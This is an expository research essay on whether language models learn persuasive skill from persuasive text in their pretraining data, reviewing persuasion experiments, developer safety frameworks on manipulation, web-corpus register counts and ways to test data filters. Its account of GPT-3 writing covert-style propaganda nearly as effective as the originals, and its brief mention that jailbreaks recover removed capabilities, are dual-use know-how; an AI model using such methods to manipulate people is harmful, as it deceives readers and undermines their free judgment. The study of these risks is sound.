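# Persuasive text in pretraining data as the source of language models' persuasive skill

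## Base models, persuasive text and the two questions

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, including a great deal of writing meant to sell something, win votes or change minds. Models trained this way can write advertisements and speeches, and some now shift people's opinions further than skilled human persuaders do in text conversations. Nobody has yet established whether this ability comes from the persuasive text in their training data, or whether developers could remove the ability by removing that text. No published experiment is known to have removed persuasive text from a model's training data and then measured how well the model persuades.

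### What a model learns by predicting text

Developers call this first stage pretraining, and the body of text the pretraining corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the average loss

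$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it on the strength of the tokens before it. Take an advertisement that contains the words "buy one, get one free". A model that gives "free" a probability of 0.1 at that point incurs a loss of about 2.3 on the token, and a model that gives it 0.9 incurs about 0.1.

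To keep the loss low across a whole web corpus, a model has to learn the conventions of every common kind of text. For example, recipes list ingredients before steps, and advertisements tend to name a problem before they name the product. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first line of a campaign speech, it writes more of the speech. Plain requests often work badly. A base model may follow "Write an advertisement for a bicycle" with four more writing exercises, because on the web such a line often appears in a list of exercises.

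The pretraining loss does not measure how a text affected its readers. A token from an advertisement that sold nothing counts as much as a token from a very profitable one. Pretraining therefore teaches a model what persuasive writing usually looks like, and how persuasive this makes the model is a separate question.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining and turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and make the high-scoring kind more likely. Researchers differ on how much each stage contributes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe pretraining as giving models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", with post-training merely drawing them out in a usable form. In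 the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Both can be right, since drawing out an existing ability well also raises measured performance. The difference matters for persuasion because removing persuasive text from pretraining data can only take away the skill that pretraining supplied.

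### Persuasion, and three properties that are easy to confuse

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, while leaving them free to refuse. Persuasive text is text written mainly to persuade, such as advertisements, opinion columns, speeches, sales copy and propaganda. The definition depends on purpose, not success, so it includes an advertisement that persuades nobody and excludes a news report written to inform, even if the report turns thousands of readers against a minister. Much of what changes minds on the web may therefore fall outside the category. Manipulation is narrower than persuasion and refers to influence by illegitimate means, such as deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, though developers' safety documents draw the line in different places.

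A language model can have persuasive skill, a tendency to persuade unasked, and opinions. Suppose a town is planning a bypass, and a resident asks a model for a letter in favour of it. The model has persuasive skill if people who read the letter become more favourable to the road than people who read something unrelated. It has a tendency to persuade unasked if it argues for the road when another resident asks only for the facts about the plan. It has an opinion, though only in the sense that its answers lean one way, if it picks "build it" whenever someone asks it to choose. It may have absorbed that lean from the balance of views in its pretraining data.

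A model's persuasive skill, its tendency to persuade and its opinions can vary independently. A model may write a very persuasive letter for either side on request, yet never steer anyone unasked and favor neither side itself. The three also need different tests. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy separately from propensity, which correspond roughly to skill and tendency. Its participants state their attitudes, are assigned either to a comparison group without AI or to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering, and then state their attitudes again. Testing for opinions requires giving the model itself a questionnaire. To judge a claim that a filter "reduces persuasion", readers need to know which of the three was measured. Deleting opinion columns, for example, might well change a model's opinions without changing its skill.

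### How models compare with expert persuaders

Recent evidence makes language models' persuasive skill hard to dismiss. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first circulated in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

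| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

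The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead in the last row comes from a comparison within the coaching experiment alone. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

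Part of the explanation seems to be volume. The AI wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The experiment shows that the amount of text and its speed matter, but it changed length, speed and content together, so the evidence for a special role of claims is a correlation across 13 averages. The slowed-down AI also still did as well as coached champions, so volume explains its lead over experts but not how it came to argue at their level.

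The participants were paid to take part in sustained text chats, which few campaigns could arrange. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers reached again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### What developers' safety rules cover

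OpenAI used to track persuasion among the capabilities that might cause severe harm. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, had a "Critical" level for models able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, which no longer include persuasion because OpenAI says it does not meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced, and argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may need a response from society as a whole but that the developer is still responsible for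 its own part.

That version still seems to be in force, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement on 1 September. It may soon be replaced, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, brings persuasion back under the name of harmful manipulation. It lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release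 to work better than testing beforehand.

Google DeepMind (2025) went further in September 2025 by introducing a critical capability level for manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps this level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably lead to severe additional harm. Google too labels the level exploratory. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, since the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

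The precautions all apply once a base model exists, and they act on what the model does or on who uses it. Google's examples for a model with dangerous capabilities include safety post-training, monitoring, user verification and the patching of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's are mostly monitoring and investigation. The latest revision of OpenAI's behaviour rules, from 29 October 2026, works the same way. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the rules now include human agency as one of five core values and call for models to help users make their own decisions. Such a rule affects the model's tendency to persuade but leaves the skill in place, available to anyone who gets past the rule.

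### Filtering before the model learns

Rathi and Radford argue that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard, and that users can recover it through jailbreaks or further training. They therefore favor filtering the pretraining data, which means removing chosen documents or tokens before or during pretraining so that the model never learns from them. One example they give of the goal is a model that helps people write good prose but does not help run disinformation campaigns. Their experiments were on medicine, where filtering sharply reduced the ability of small models.

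A web corpus is too large for people to read, so developers use a classifier, a model that takes relatively little compute and scores each document by how likely it is to be unwanted. They then remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold. They measure how well the filter works by its precision, the share of removed text that was unwanted, and its recall, the share of unwanted text that was removed.

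Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of 1,000 are persuasive, and the filter removes 120 documents, 80 of them persuasive. Precision is 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent, and recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The corpus has lost 40 non-persuasive documents and kept 20 persuasive ones. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter removes 300 documents, 95 of them persuasive, recall rises to 95 per cent, but precision drops to 32 per cent and the corpus loses 205 of its 900 non-persuasive documents.

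Which mistake matters more depends on how much text a model needs to learn a skill. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned some basic French from small amounts of it in otherwise English documents. If models can learn persuasion from similarly small amounts of text, the leftover documents could matter a good deal, and so could sales pitches on pages that are mostly about something else, such as recipes.

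### Two questions and three possible sources

The first question is whether pretraining on the web inevitably makes a model persuasive. In a weak sense it almost certainly does if the corpus is unfiltered, because the corpus contains persuasive text and a model lowers its loss by learning to produce similar text. The stronger claim, and the one worth testing, is that a model would become persuasive from the rest of the web even if it never saw an advertisement or a speech.

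The second question is whether a filter could be targeted enough to noticeably reduce persuasive skill without harming writing in general. An encouraging answer to the first question does not settle this one, because a model may also learn from opinion columns and speeches how to build an argument or hold a reader's attention. Filtering them out could then weaken the model's essays along with its persuasive skill.

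Both answers turn on where the skill comes from, and there are three candidates.

On one account, a model learns to persuade from persuasive text itself, including how a copywriter orders an appeal and which objection a speaker answers first. If so, a model trained without such text should persuade clearly worse than one trained with an equal amount of other text removed.

**General language competence and knowledge.** Clear prose and relevant facts can persuade people, and models can learn both from encyclopedias, textbooks and news. The claim counts of Hackenburg and colleagues fit this account. So does earlier work reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more than the model's size or tailoring to the individual. But inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, so the ability to produce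 plausible, relevant assertions may matter more than knowledge. A model could learn from advocates' writing how to choose those assertions. If this second account is largely right, even perfectly filtering persuasive text out of the pretraining data would do little to reduce a model's persuasive skill.

Developers often use human ratings in post-training, and people may well rate an answer highly because it convinces them. If persuasive skill comes from this training, a base model should persuade poorly and improve afterwards, whatever its corpus contained. The comparison with expert humans cannot test this because every AI in it was a finished assistant, and each one in the policy debates was also instructed to persuade by supplying information.

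The accounts are compatible. A model might learn facts from encyclopedias and how to address an audience from advertising, and post-training might teach it to combine the two when someone asks. Filtering persuasive text out of the pretraining data could at best remove advertising's contribution.

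## How much of a web corpus is persuasive text

There is no known published count of the persuasive text in a web corpus, and web pages carry no label for their purpose. Researchers have instead sorted pages by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or advertising. In one large English corpus, the registers closest to persuasion make up roughly 30 per cent of the text. The true share of persuasive text could be higher or lower, because those registers include many pages that mainly inform, and because people also persuade in news stories, forum posts and novels.

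### Sorting pages by register

*Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of nearly 50,000 web texts that people labeled by register. The current labeling scheme divides nine main registers into 25 subregisters. One main register, Informational Persuasion, includes a subregister for descriptions meant to sell something.

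Annotators can give a page several labels, since a page may tell the story of a family vineyard and also sell its wine. They disagree fairly often. Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, built French and Swedish collections on the same scheme, and before the annotators discussed their differences their agreement was 78 per cent for French and 84 per cent for Swedish. The measure was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

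$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and is high only when both are high.

Researchers then train a classifier on the hand-labelled pages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) applies such a classifier to HPLT v2, an open corpus of about 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages, drawn from two large web archives. The classifier scores each page for each register and assigns a label when the score passes a threshold, which is 0.4 for English. Suppose a hotel's page about local walks scores 0.7 for Informational Description and 0.5 for Informational Persuasion. It would get both labels at a threshold of 0.4 but only the description label at 0.6, so raising the threshold would lower the measured amount of persuasion in the corpus without any change to the pages.

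The classifier's average F1 is 77 per cent on the five languages it was trained on and 66 per cent on eleven others. Since 77 per cent is close to the agreement between the French annotators, much of the error may come from pages whose register is unclear even to people. The average covers all registers, so the classifier could be much better or worse on advertisements. Finer categories would not necessarily help, because web registers blend into one another and are harder to tell apart the more narrowly researchers define them, as *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) notes from earlier work.

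### The count for English

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, counted the English tokens in HPLT v2 by register, because they wanted to train small models on one register at a time. They used a version from which the HPLT team had removed near-duplicates but not low-quality pages, since further cleaning might have affected some registers more than others. The table shows their token counts alongside the percentages Burchell and colleagues give for English pages with a single label.

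| Register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) | Share of the nine-label total | Pages with this label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24% | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19% | 18.1% |
| **Informational Persuasion** | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 15% | 10.8% |
| **Opinion** | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 15% | 5.4% |
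| Interactive Discussion | Forums | 314 | 11% | 6.5% |
| Machine Translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 11% | 3.3% |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 4% | 1.8% |
| **Spoken** | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 1% | 0.5% |

The nine labels total 2,849 billion tokens. The three registers in bold, which contain most of the obvious advertising, opinion writing and speeches, account for 869 billion, or about 30 per cent.

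These shares are approximate because a page can carry more than one label. Burchell and colleagues found several labels on 23.6 per cent of English pages and none on 2.5 per cent. If a page with two labels counts in full under both, the total of 2,849 billion tokens includes some text twice. If pages with several labels also hold 23.6 per cent of the tokens and have exactly two labels each, the corpus would contain about 2,350 billion distinct tokens, and Informational Persuasion would cover about 18 per cent of them instead of 15.

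The count may also leave out mixed pages. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) put the English part of HPLT v2 at 3.9 trillion tokens even after low-quality pages were removed, far more than the total for the nine labels. The comparison is loose because the two teams split text into tokens differently. But leaving out mixed pages would also explain why Myntti and colleagues list 781 billion tokens for one subregister of Informational Description and only 695 billion for the whole register. If mixed pages are missing from the main registers, the 15 per cent for Informational Persuasion covers only unmixed pages, and the corpus also contains an unknown amount of advertising on mixed pages.

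If the classifier is right, between 16.4 and 40 per cent of pages in the English corpus carry at least one of the labels Informational Persuasion, Opinion and Spoken. The lower figure counts pages that have one of these as their only label. The upper figure adds every page with several labels, whether or not they include one of the three.

A text can carry one of these labels without being written mainly to persuade. Commercial sites also publish delivery terms and technical specifications. Opinion includes a customer's report that a kettle leaks as well as a column meant to change readers' votes. Spoken contains both interviews and speeches, so a filter that removed the whole register to exclude the speeches would also remove the interviews, although the register is so small that little text would be lost.

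English may also be a poor guide to other languages. In HPLT 3.0, a newer and larger version of the corpus, Oepen and colleagues found that Informational Persuasion was the most common register in several large European languages. It ranged from 31 per cent of documents in German to 37 per cent in Czech, and descriptions meant to sell something were especially frequent. The largest category they list for English is descriptions of a thing or person, at 33 per cent. Part of the difference may come from processing, because the team removed near-duplicates across the whole collection for most languages but only within each crawl for English. Even so, a developer who tests a filter for persuasive text on English and then applies it to Czech could lose more than a third of the documents. Some smaller corpora contain other forms of persuasion, such as the religious blogs and sermons that make up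 34 per cent of the Sanskrit documents.

### What ordinary quality filters already remove

A different way of sorting the web gives a similar figure for advertising. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics, such as politics or health, and 24 formats, such as product page or tutorial. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They used these classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of English web text from which simple rules had already removed noise and duplicates. The format classifier agreed with the large model on 92 per cent of the pages where the large model was confident, but this doesn't measure agreement with people.

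Each page gets one topic and one format, so the shares add up to 100 per cent. A vineyard's page that tells a story and sells wine goes under whichever format is more prominent. Product pages make up 11.5 per cent of the tokens and spam or advertising 2.2 per cent. Their total of 13.7 per cent is close to the 15 per cent for Informational Persuasion in HPLT v2.

The match is partly luck, since the categories don't cover exactly the same kinds of text. Product pages include university course descriptions. The spam category includes pages of search keywords and pages with no apparent purpose, while press releases fall under organisational news. No format corresponds to opinion writing. Editorials share a category with obituaries and memoirs, and speeches share one with court transcripts. Personal blogs, the largest format at 22.9 per cent, probably contain a good deal of argument.

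Wettig and colleagues also measured how these formats are affected by two filters that developers use to select high-quality text. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters change how much persuasive text remains, although neither targets it.

| Format | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
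|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam or advertising | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisational news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Audio transcript, including speeches | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

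The percentages understate the loss of advertising because the filtered corpora are much smaller. Each filter kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15 per cent. Product pages fell from 23 billion tokens to about 1.2 billion under FineWeb-Edu and 0.8 billion under DCLM-fasttext, a loss of around 95 per cent. Nonfiction writing fell from 13.2 billion to 4.1 billion and 3.3 billion, so between a quarter and a third of it remained. A developer who filters less strictly would keep more of every kind of text, including advertising.

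If a developer already uses a quality filter of this kind, most of the sales copy is gone, and a further filter against product pages would remove only 3 or 4 per cent of what is left. The remaining persuasive text is more likely to consist of essays, editorials and arguments between forum users. DCLM-fasttext even raises the share of pages about politics from 7.9 to 12.4 per cent. Anyone who claims to have removed a certain percentage of persuasive text should therefore state whether the percentage refers to the corpus before or after quality filtering.

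### State media and propaganda

Propaganda is harder to count than advertising because it often looks like ordinary news. One approach is to count it by publisher. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media in FineWeb, an open English corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens, and in its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of media outlets, and extracted every page from those outlets' websites, which produced 118 million articles in 114 languages.

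State media supplied a tiny share of English pages, at 0.36 per cent in 2013, about 0.6 per cent at a peak in early 2017, and 0.19 per cent in 2025. From 2013 to 2025, the proportion of those pages that came from editorially controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. Because state media's overall share fell, pages from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to about 0.18 per cent of all English pages.

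Li and colleagues trace the rise to two events. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. The sharper jump, from late 2024, happened mostly because independent publishers began to block the crawlers that collect web pages, and their pages fell several-fold. The ratings add some uncertainty, because the researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. The 2022 ratings give the same pattern at a lower level, with the controlled share rising from 33 to 82 per cent.

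The figures are much larger in languages with little web text. State media account for 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, and 58.5 per cent of those come from government-controlled outlets, so these outlets publish about one Uyghur page in ten. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, state media account for 7.7 per cent of pages, all from independent outlets.

The Norwegian case shows why these numbers are not a count of propaganda. State media is defined by ownership, funding and control, so it includes the BBC as well as the Russian channel RT, and Li and colleagues don't judge whether any outlet's reporting is true. Even tightly controlled outlets publish football results and entertainment, partly to attract an audience for their political messages. Propaganda also comes from publishers that a list of state media would leave out, such as parties, private broadcasters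 and anonymous websites. The amount of propaganda in a corpus could therefore be higher or lower than the audit's figures.

By measuring how much of a corpus is persuasive text, developers may also learn more about a model's opinions than about its persuasive skill. Li and colleagues cite work by Waight and colleagues, who continued a model's pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state and found that the model became more favourable to the Chinese government.

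### Persuasion inside other kinds of text

All these counts classify whole pages or whole publishers, but persuasion often takes up only part of a page. A 3,000-word article on knife sharpening may contain a 200-word pitch for a particular whetstone, and a classifier that scores the whole page will probably label it as instructions. Allowing several labels helps when the mixture is obvious, as with the vineyard, but not when the persuasive part is short. Wettig and colleagues' system would miss the pitch because it records only the most prominent format.

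Some of the persuasive text hidden in other kinds of writing may be very good teaching material. History textbooks reprint famous speeches, and rhetoric textbooks also explain why the speeches worked. Novels show a lawyer swaying a jury or a swindler talking a widow out of her savings, and how the listeners respond. Scientific papers mostly describe, but their introductions argue that a problem deserves attention and their discussions answer objections in advance. User reviews report a fault and then urge strangers not to buy.

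Forum threads are closer than advertisements to the text chats in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuaders, because people in a thread reply to each other. One member may propose to buy a house, another may object, and the two may argue over ten posts until one gives in. Myntti and colleagues count 314 billion tokens of forum text, none of it under the three registers closest to persuasion.

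There seems to be no published measurement of how much persuasive text these other registers contain. The English HPLT count has 1,980 billion tokens outside the Informational Persuasion, Opinion and Spoken registers. If a hypothetical 5 per cent of that text were persuasive, it would amount to 99 billion tokens, three times the size of the Spoken register. Removing all three registers from a training corpus would leave that persuasive text in.

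Whether 99 billion tokens would be enough to learn from is a separate matter, though GPT-2's French suggests that small remainders can count.

When Burchell and colleagues prepared HPLT v2, their software extracted the main text of each page and dropped reader comments, menus and other material around the article. Arguments in the comments below a news story are therefore missing from both the register counts and the training data of any model that uses the corpus. A developer who keeps the comments will have more persuasive text than the HPLT figures imply.

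If a page of sharpening instructions includes a pitch for a whetstone, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the pitch or discard the instructions with it. Finding the persuasive passages within such pages would require software that scores sentences or paragraphs, such as the detectors researchers have built for individual persuasion techniques.

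## How to measure the persuasive skill of a base model

The most direct way to judge a pretraining data filter is to test the base model, before post-training can add persuasive skill. But a base model tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out, so researchers can't simply ask it for an argument.

Researchers can get persuasive text from a base model in two ways. They can write a prompt that a persuasive text would naturally continue, usually by putting a few examples first. Or they can give every base model the same small amount of instruction tuning and then ask each one for an argument. Both methods add something that pretraining did not supply, so a fair test has to use exactly the same prompt or tuning for the filtered and the unfiltered model.

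### Prompting with examples

The best-known experiment of the first kind is in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The team took six short English propaganda articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran, and used GPT-3 to write new articles on the same topics. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics, to set the style and structure, and one or two sentences from the original article, to set the point to make. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all, and the team rejected outputs only for being too long or too short.

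In December 2021 the team surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent first rated their agreement with one-sentence summaries of the propagandist's claims on four of the topics, without reading an article. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated their agreement with those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

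| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Articles that GPT-3 wrote with almost no human help raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original propaganda. Two versions with some human editing did not differ significantly from the original propaganda in their effect. In one, a person read the 18 articles and removed two that never made the intended claim. In the other, the team corrected the language of the example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with a plain statement of the claim.

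The 52.7 per cent in the last row is probably too high. The team picked the best article on each topic by how respondents had reacted to it, so some of those articles came out best by chance. A propagandist without a survey would have to guess which article was most persuasive. The originals also didn't benefit from selection, since there was only one on each topic.

These articles came from a base version of GPT-3. OpenAI already had instruction-tuned versions in limited release at the time, and whether the model was instruction-tuned matters for tracing where its persuasive skill comes from. Goldstein and colleagues name the model as GPT-3 davinci, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists among the "base GPT-3 models", separately from davinci-instruct-beta and the text-davinci series. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), instruction-tuned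 models became the default for its customers only in January 2022, a month after the survey.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that persuasive skill comes entirely from post-training, since a base model without any came close to matching working propagandists in 2021. The propaganda was not especially hard to match, as only 52.4 per cent of respondents thought it well written, and the topics were easy ones for a persuader. Goldstein pointed out in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* that people may know little about such foreign policy issues and may not have made up their minds. Some of the effect may not reflect skill. Few Americans probably had a view on Saudi money for the border wall, and a single plain sentence in a news report might have convinced many of them. No group in the experiment read such a sentence, so the results can't separate the effect of arguing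 well from the effect of simply making the claim.

Few-shot prompting can also make a filter seem to have failed. If the prompt contains three propaganda articles, a model that saw none in pretraining might copy the pattern from them. That result would still be worth knowing, because a malicious user could paste in the same examples. But to find out what the model can do unaided, researchers would need a prompt that contains no persuasive writing, such as the headline and first line of an opinion column, and would have to accept that many continuations would go off topic.

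### Giving every model the same light training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) used the second method in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* to study how persuasiveness grows with a model's size, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Comparing developers' own chat versions would have been unfair, because each developer uses different and often undisclosed post-training data. The team therefore took 22 openly available base models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and trained each on the same 10,000 instructions with model answers. They also included two commercial assistants, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, which were among the strongest models of early 2024 but are now outdated.

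Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college or letting convicted felons vote. That produced 720 messages. The prompts were plain requests for a persuasive argument, in three slightly different wordings.

The team recruited 25,982 American adults online in April and May 2024 and assigned each one issue at random. 75 per cent read a message from a model, 5 per cent read a message written by people, and 20 per cent read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference between the average answer of its readers and the average answer of those who read nothing.

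For a model of average size in the sample, the effect was 5.77 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.07 to 7.48. This can't be compared with the 19.1 points in the propaganda experiment, because Goldstein and colleagues counted how many more people agreed with a claim, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far the average answer moved. If a third of readers moved from 45 to 55 on the scale and the rest did not move, the average would rise by about 3 points, but the share of people on the agreeing side would rise by 33 percentage points.

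Larger models persuaded better, but the gains shrank quickly. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so the expected difference between a model with $N_1$ parameters and one with $N_2$ is

$$\Delta = 1.26\,\ln\frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points ($1.26 \times 2.303$), though the uncertainty in the slope means the true figure could be from 1.5 to 4.3. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters should add as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step is ten times larger. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus were not significantly more persuasive than one of the 7-billion-parameter models, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

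These numbers can be used to judge filters. A filter that halved the average effect would lower it by about 2.9 points, as much as making the model ten times smaller would.

The team also found that the number of tokens a model had seen in pretraining predicted its persuasiveness far less well than its number of parameters did. Filtering out a sixth or a third of the corpus may therefore have little effect on persuasiveness through the loss of quantity alone, but this is at most weak evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

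A base model may need only light added training before its persuasive skill can be measured. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, the team tuned three versions of a Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters, each on 10,000 examples from a different public instruction set. None differed significantly in persuasiveness from Meta's own chat version of the same model, which had gone through extensive post-training. The pilot was too small to prove that they were equal, but it suggests that 10,000 ordinary examples bring out most of the persuasive skill of a base model of that size. OpenAI similarly described its instruction tuning of GPT-3 as unlocking abilities that the model already had, and gave as a reason that the tuning used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of pretraining.

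Light tuning can still contaminate a test. Public instruction sets may well include requests for slogans, cover letters or speeches, so tuning on them could restore a little of the persuasive skill that a filter had removed. For the main experiment, the team used a set of answers written by GPT-4, which was trained on unfiltered web text. They removed refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the set. Someone testing a filter would also have to search the set for persuasive answers.

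### Why the larger models did better

The most useful finding for a filter is that task completion separated the good persuaders from the bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues scored task completion from 0 to 3, giving each message one point if it was mostly correct and readable English, one if it kept to the assigned issue, and one if it argued for the assigned side. A message that was supposed to argue for abolishing the electoral college, but only recounted its history in good English, would score 2.

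Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8 per cent of the ratings. GPT-4's scores matched the human scores 96 per cent of the time, so the team used it to score the rest. Agreement between GPT-4 and the humans was lowest, at 91.5 per cent, on whether a message argued for the right side.

The team estimated that models averaging 2 or less were not persuasive at all. Persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3, and the two commercial models had already reached 3. Once the team adjusted for task completion, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. None of the other features they tried significantly predicted it, including message length, reading difficulty, vocabulary variety and the amount of moral or emotional language.

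The small models seem to have failed mostly because they wrote nonsense or lost track of the argument, while the larger ones seem to have succeeded because they argued coherently for the right side. This fits the view that persuasion comes largely from general language competence, but it doesn't prove it. As far as anyone knows, every model in the experiment had seen persuasive text in pretraining, so they may all have learned the same modest set of persuasive techniques and differed only in whether they were competent enough to use them.

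The finding matters for testing filters in two ways. First, a filtered model may persuade less because it has become a worse writer in general, and testers can distinguish this from a loss specific to persuasion only by checking the task completion scores. If persuasion drops while task completion stays near 3, that is good evidence that the filter affected something specific to persuasion. If both drop, the filter has done little more than switching to a smaller model would. Second, the test models need to be large enough to persuade at all. Filtering experiments cost least on very small models, but a model that can barely stay on topic won't persuade anyone with or without the filter, so the comparison would show no difference whatever the filter had done.

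### What later work changed

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later softened some of these claims. Their 2024 preprint announced a "log scaling law" in its title and reported that task completion appeared to account for the advantage of larger models. The peer-reviewed version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), drops the law from the title and calls task completion a "potential mediator". This caution is sensible because the researchers did not assign task completion to models at random, and a model that stays on topic probably also reasons better and knows more.

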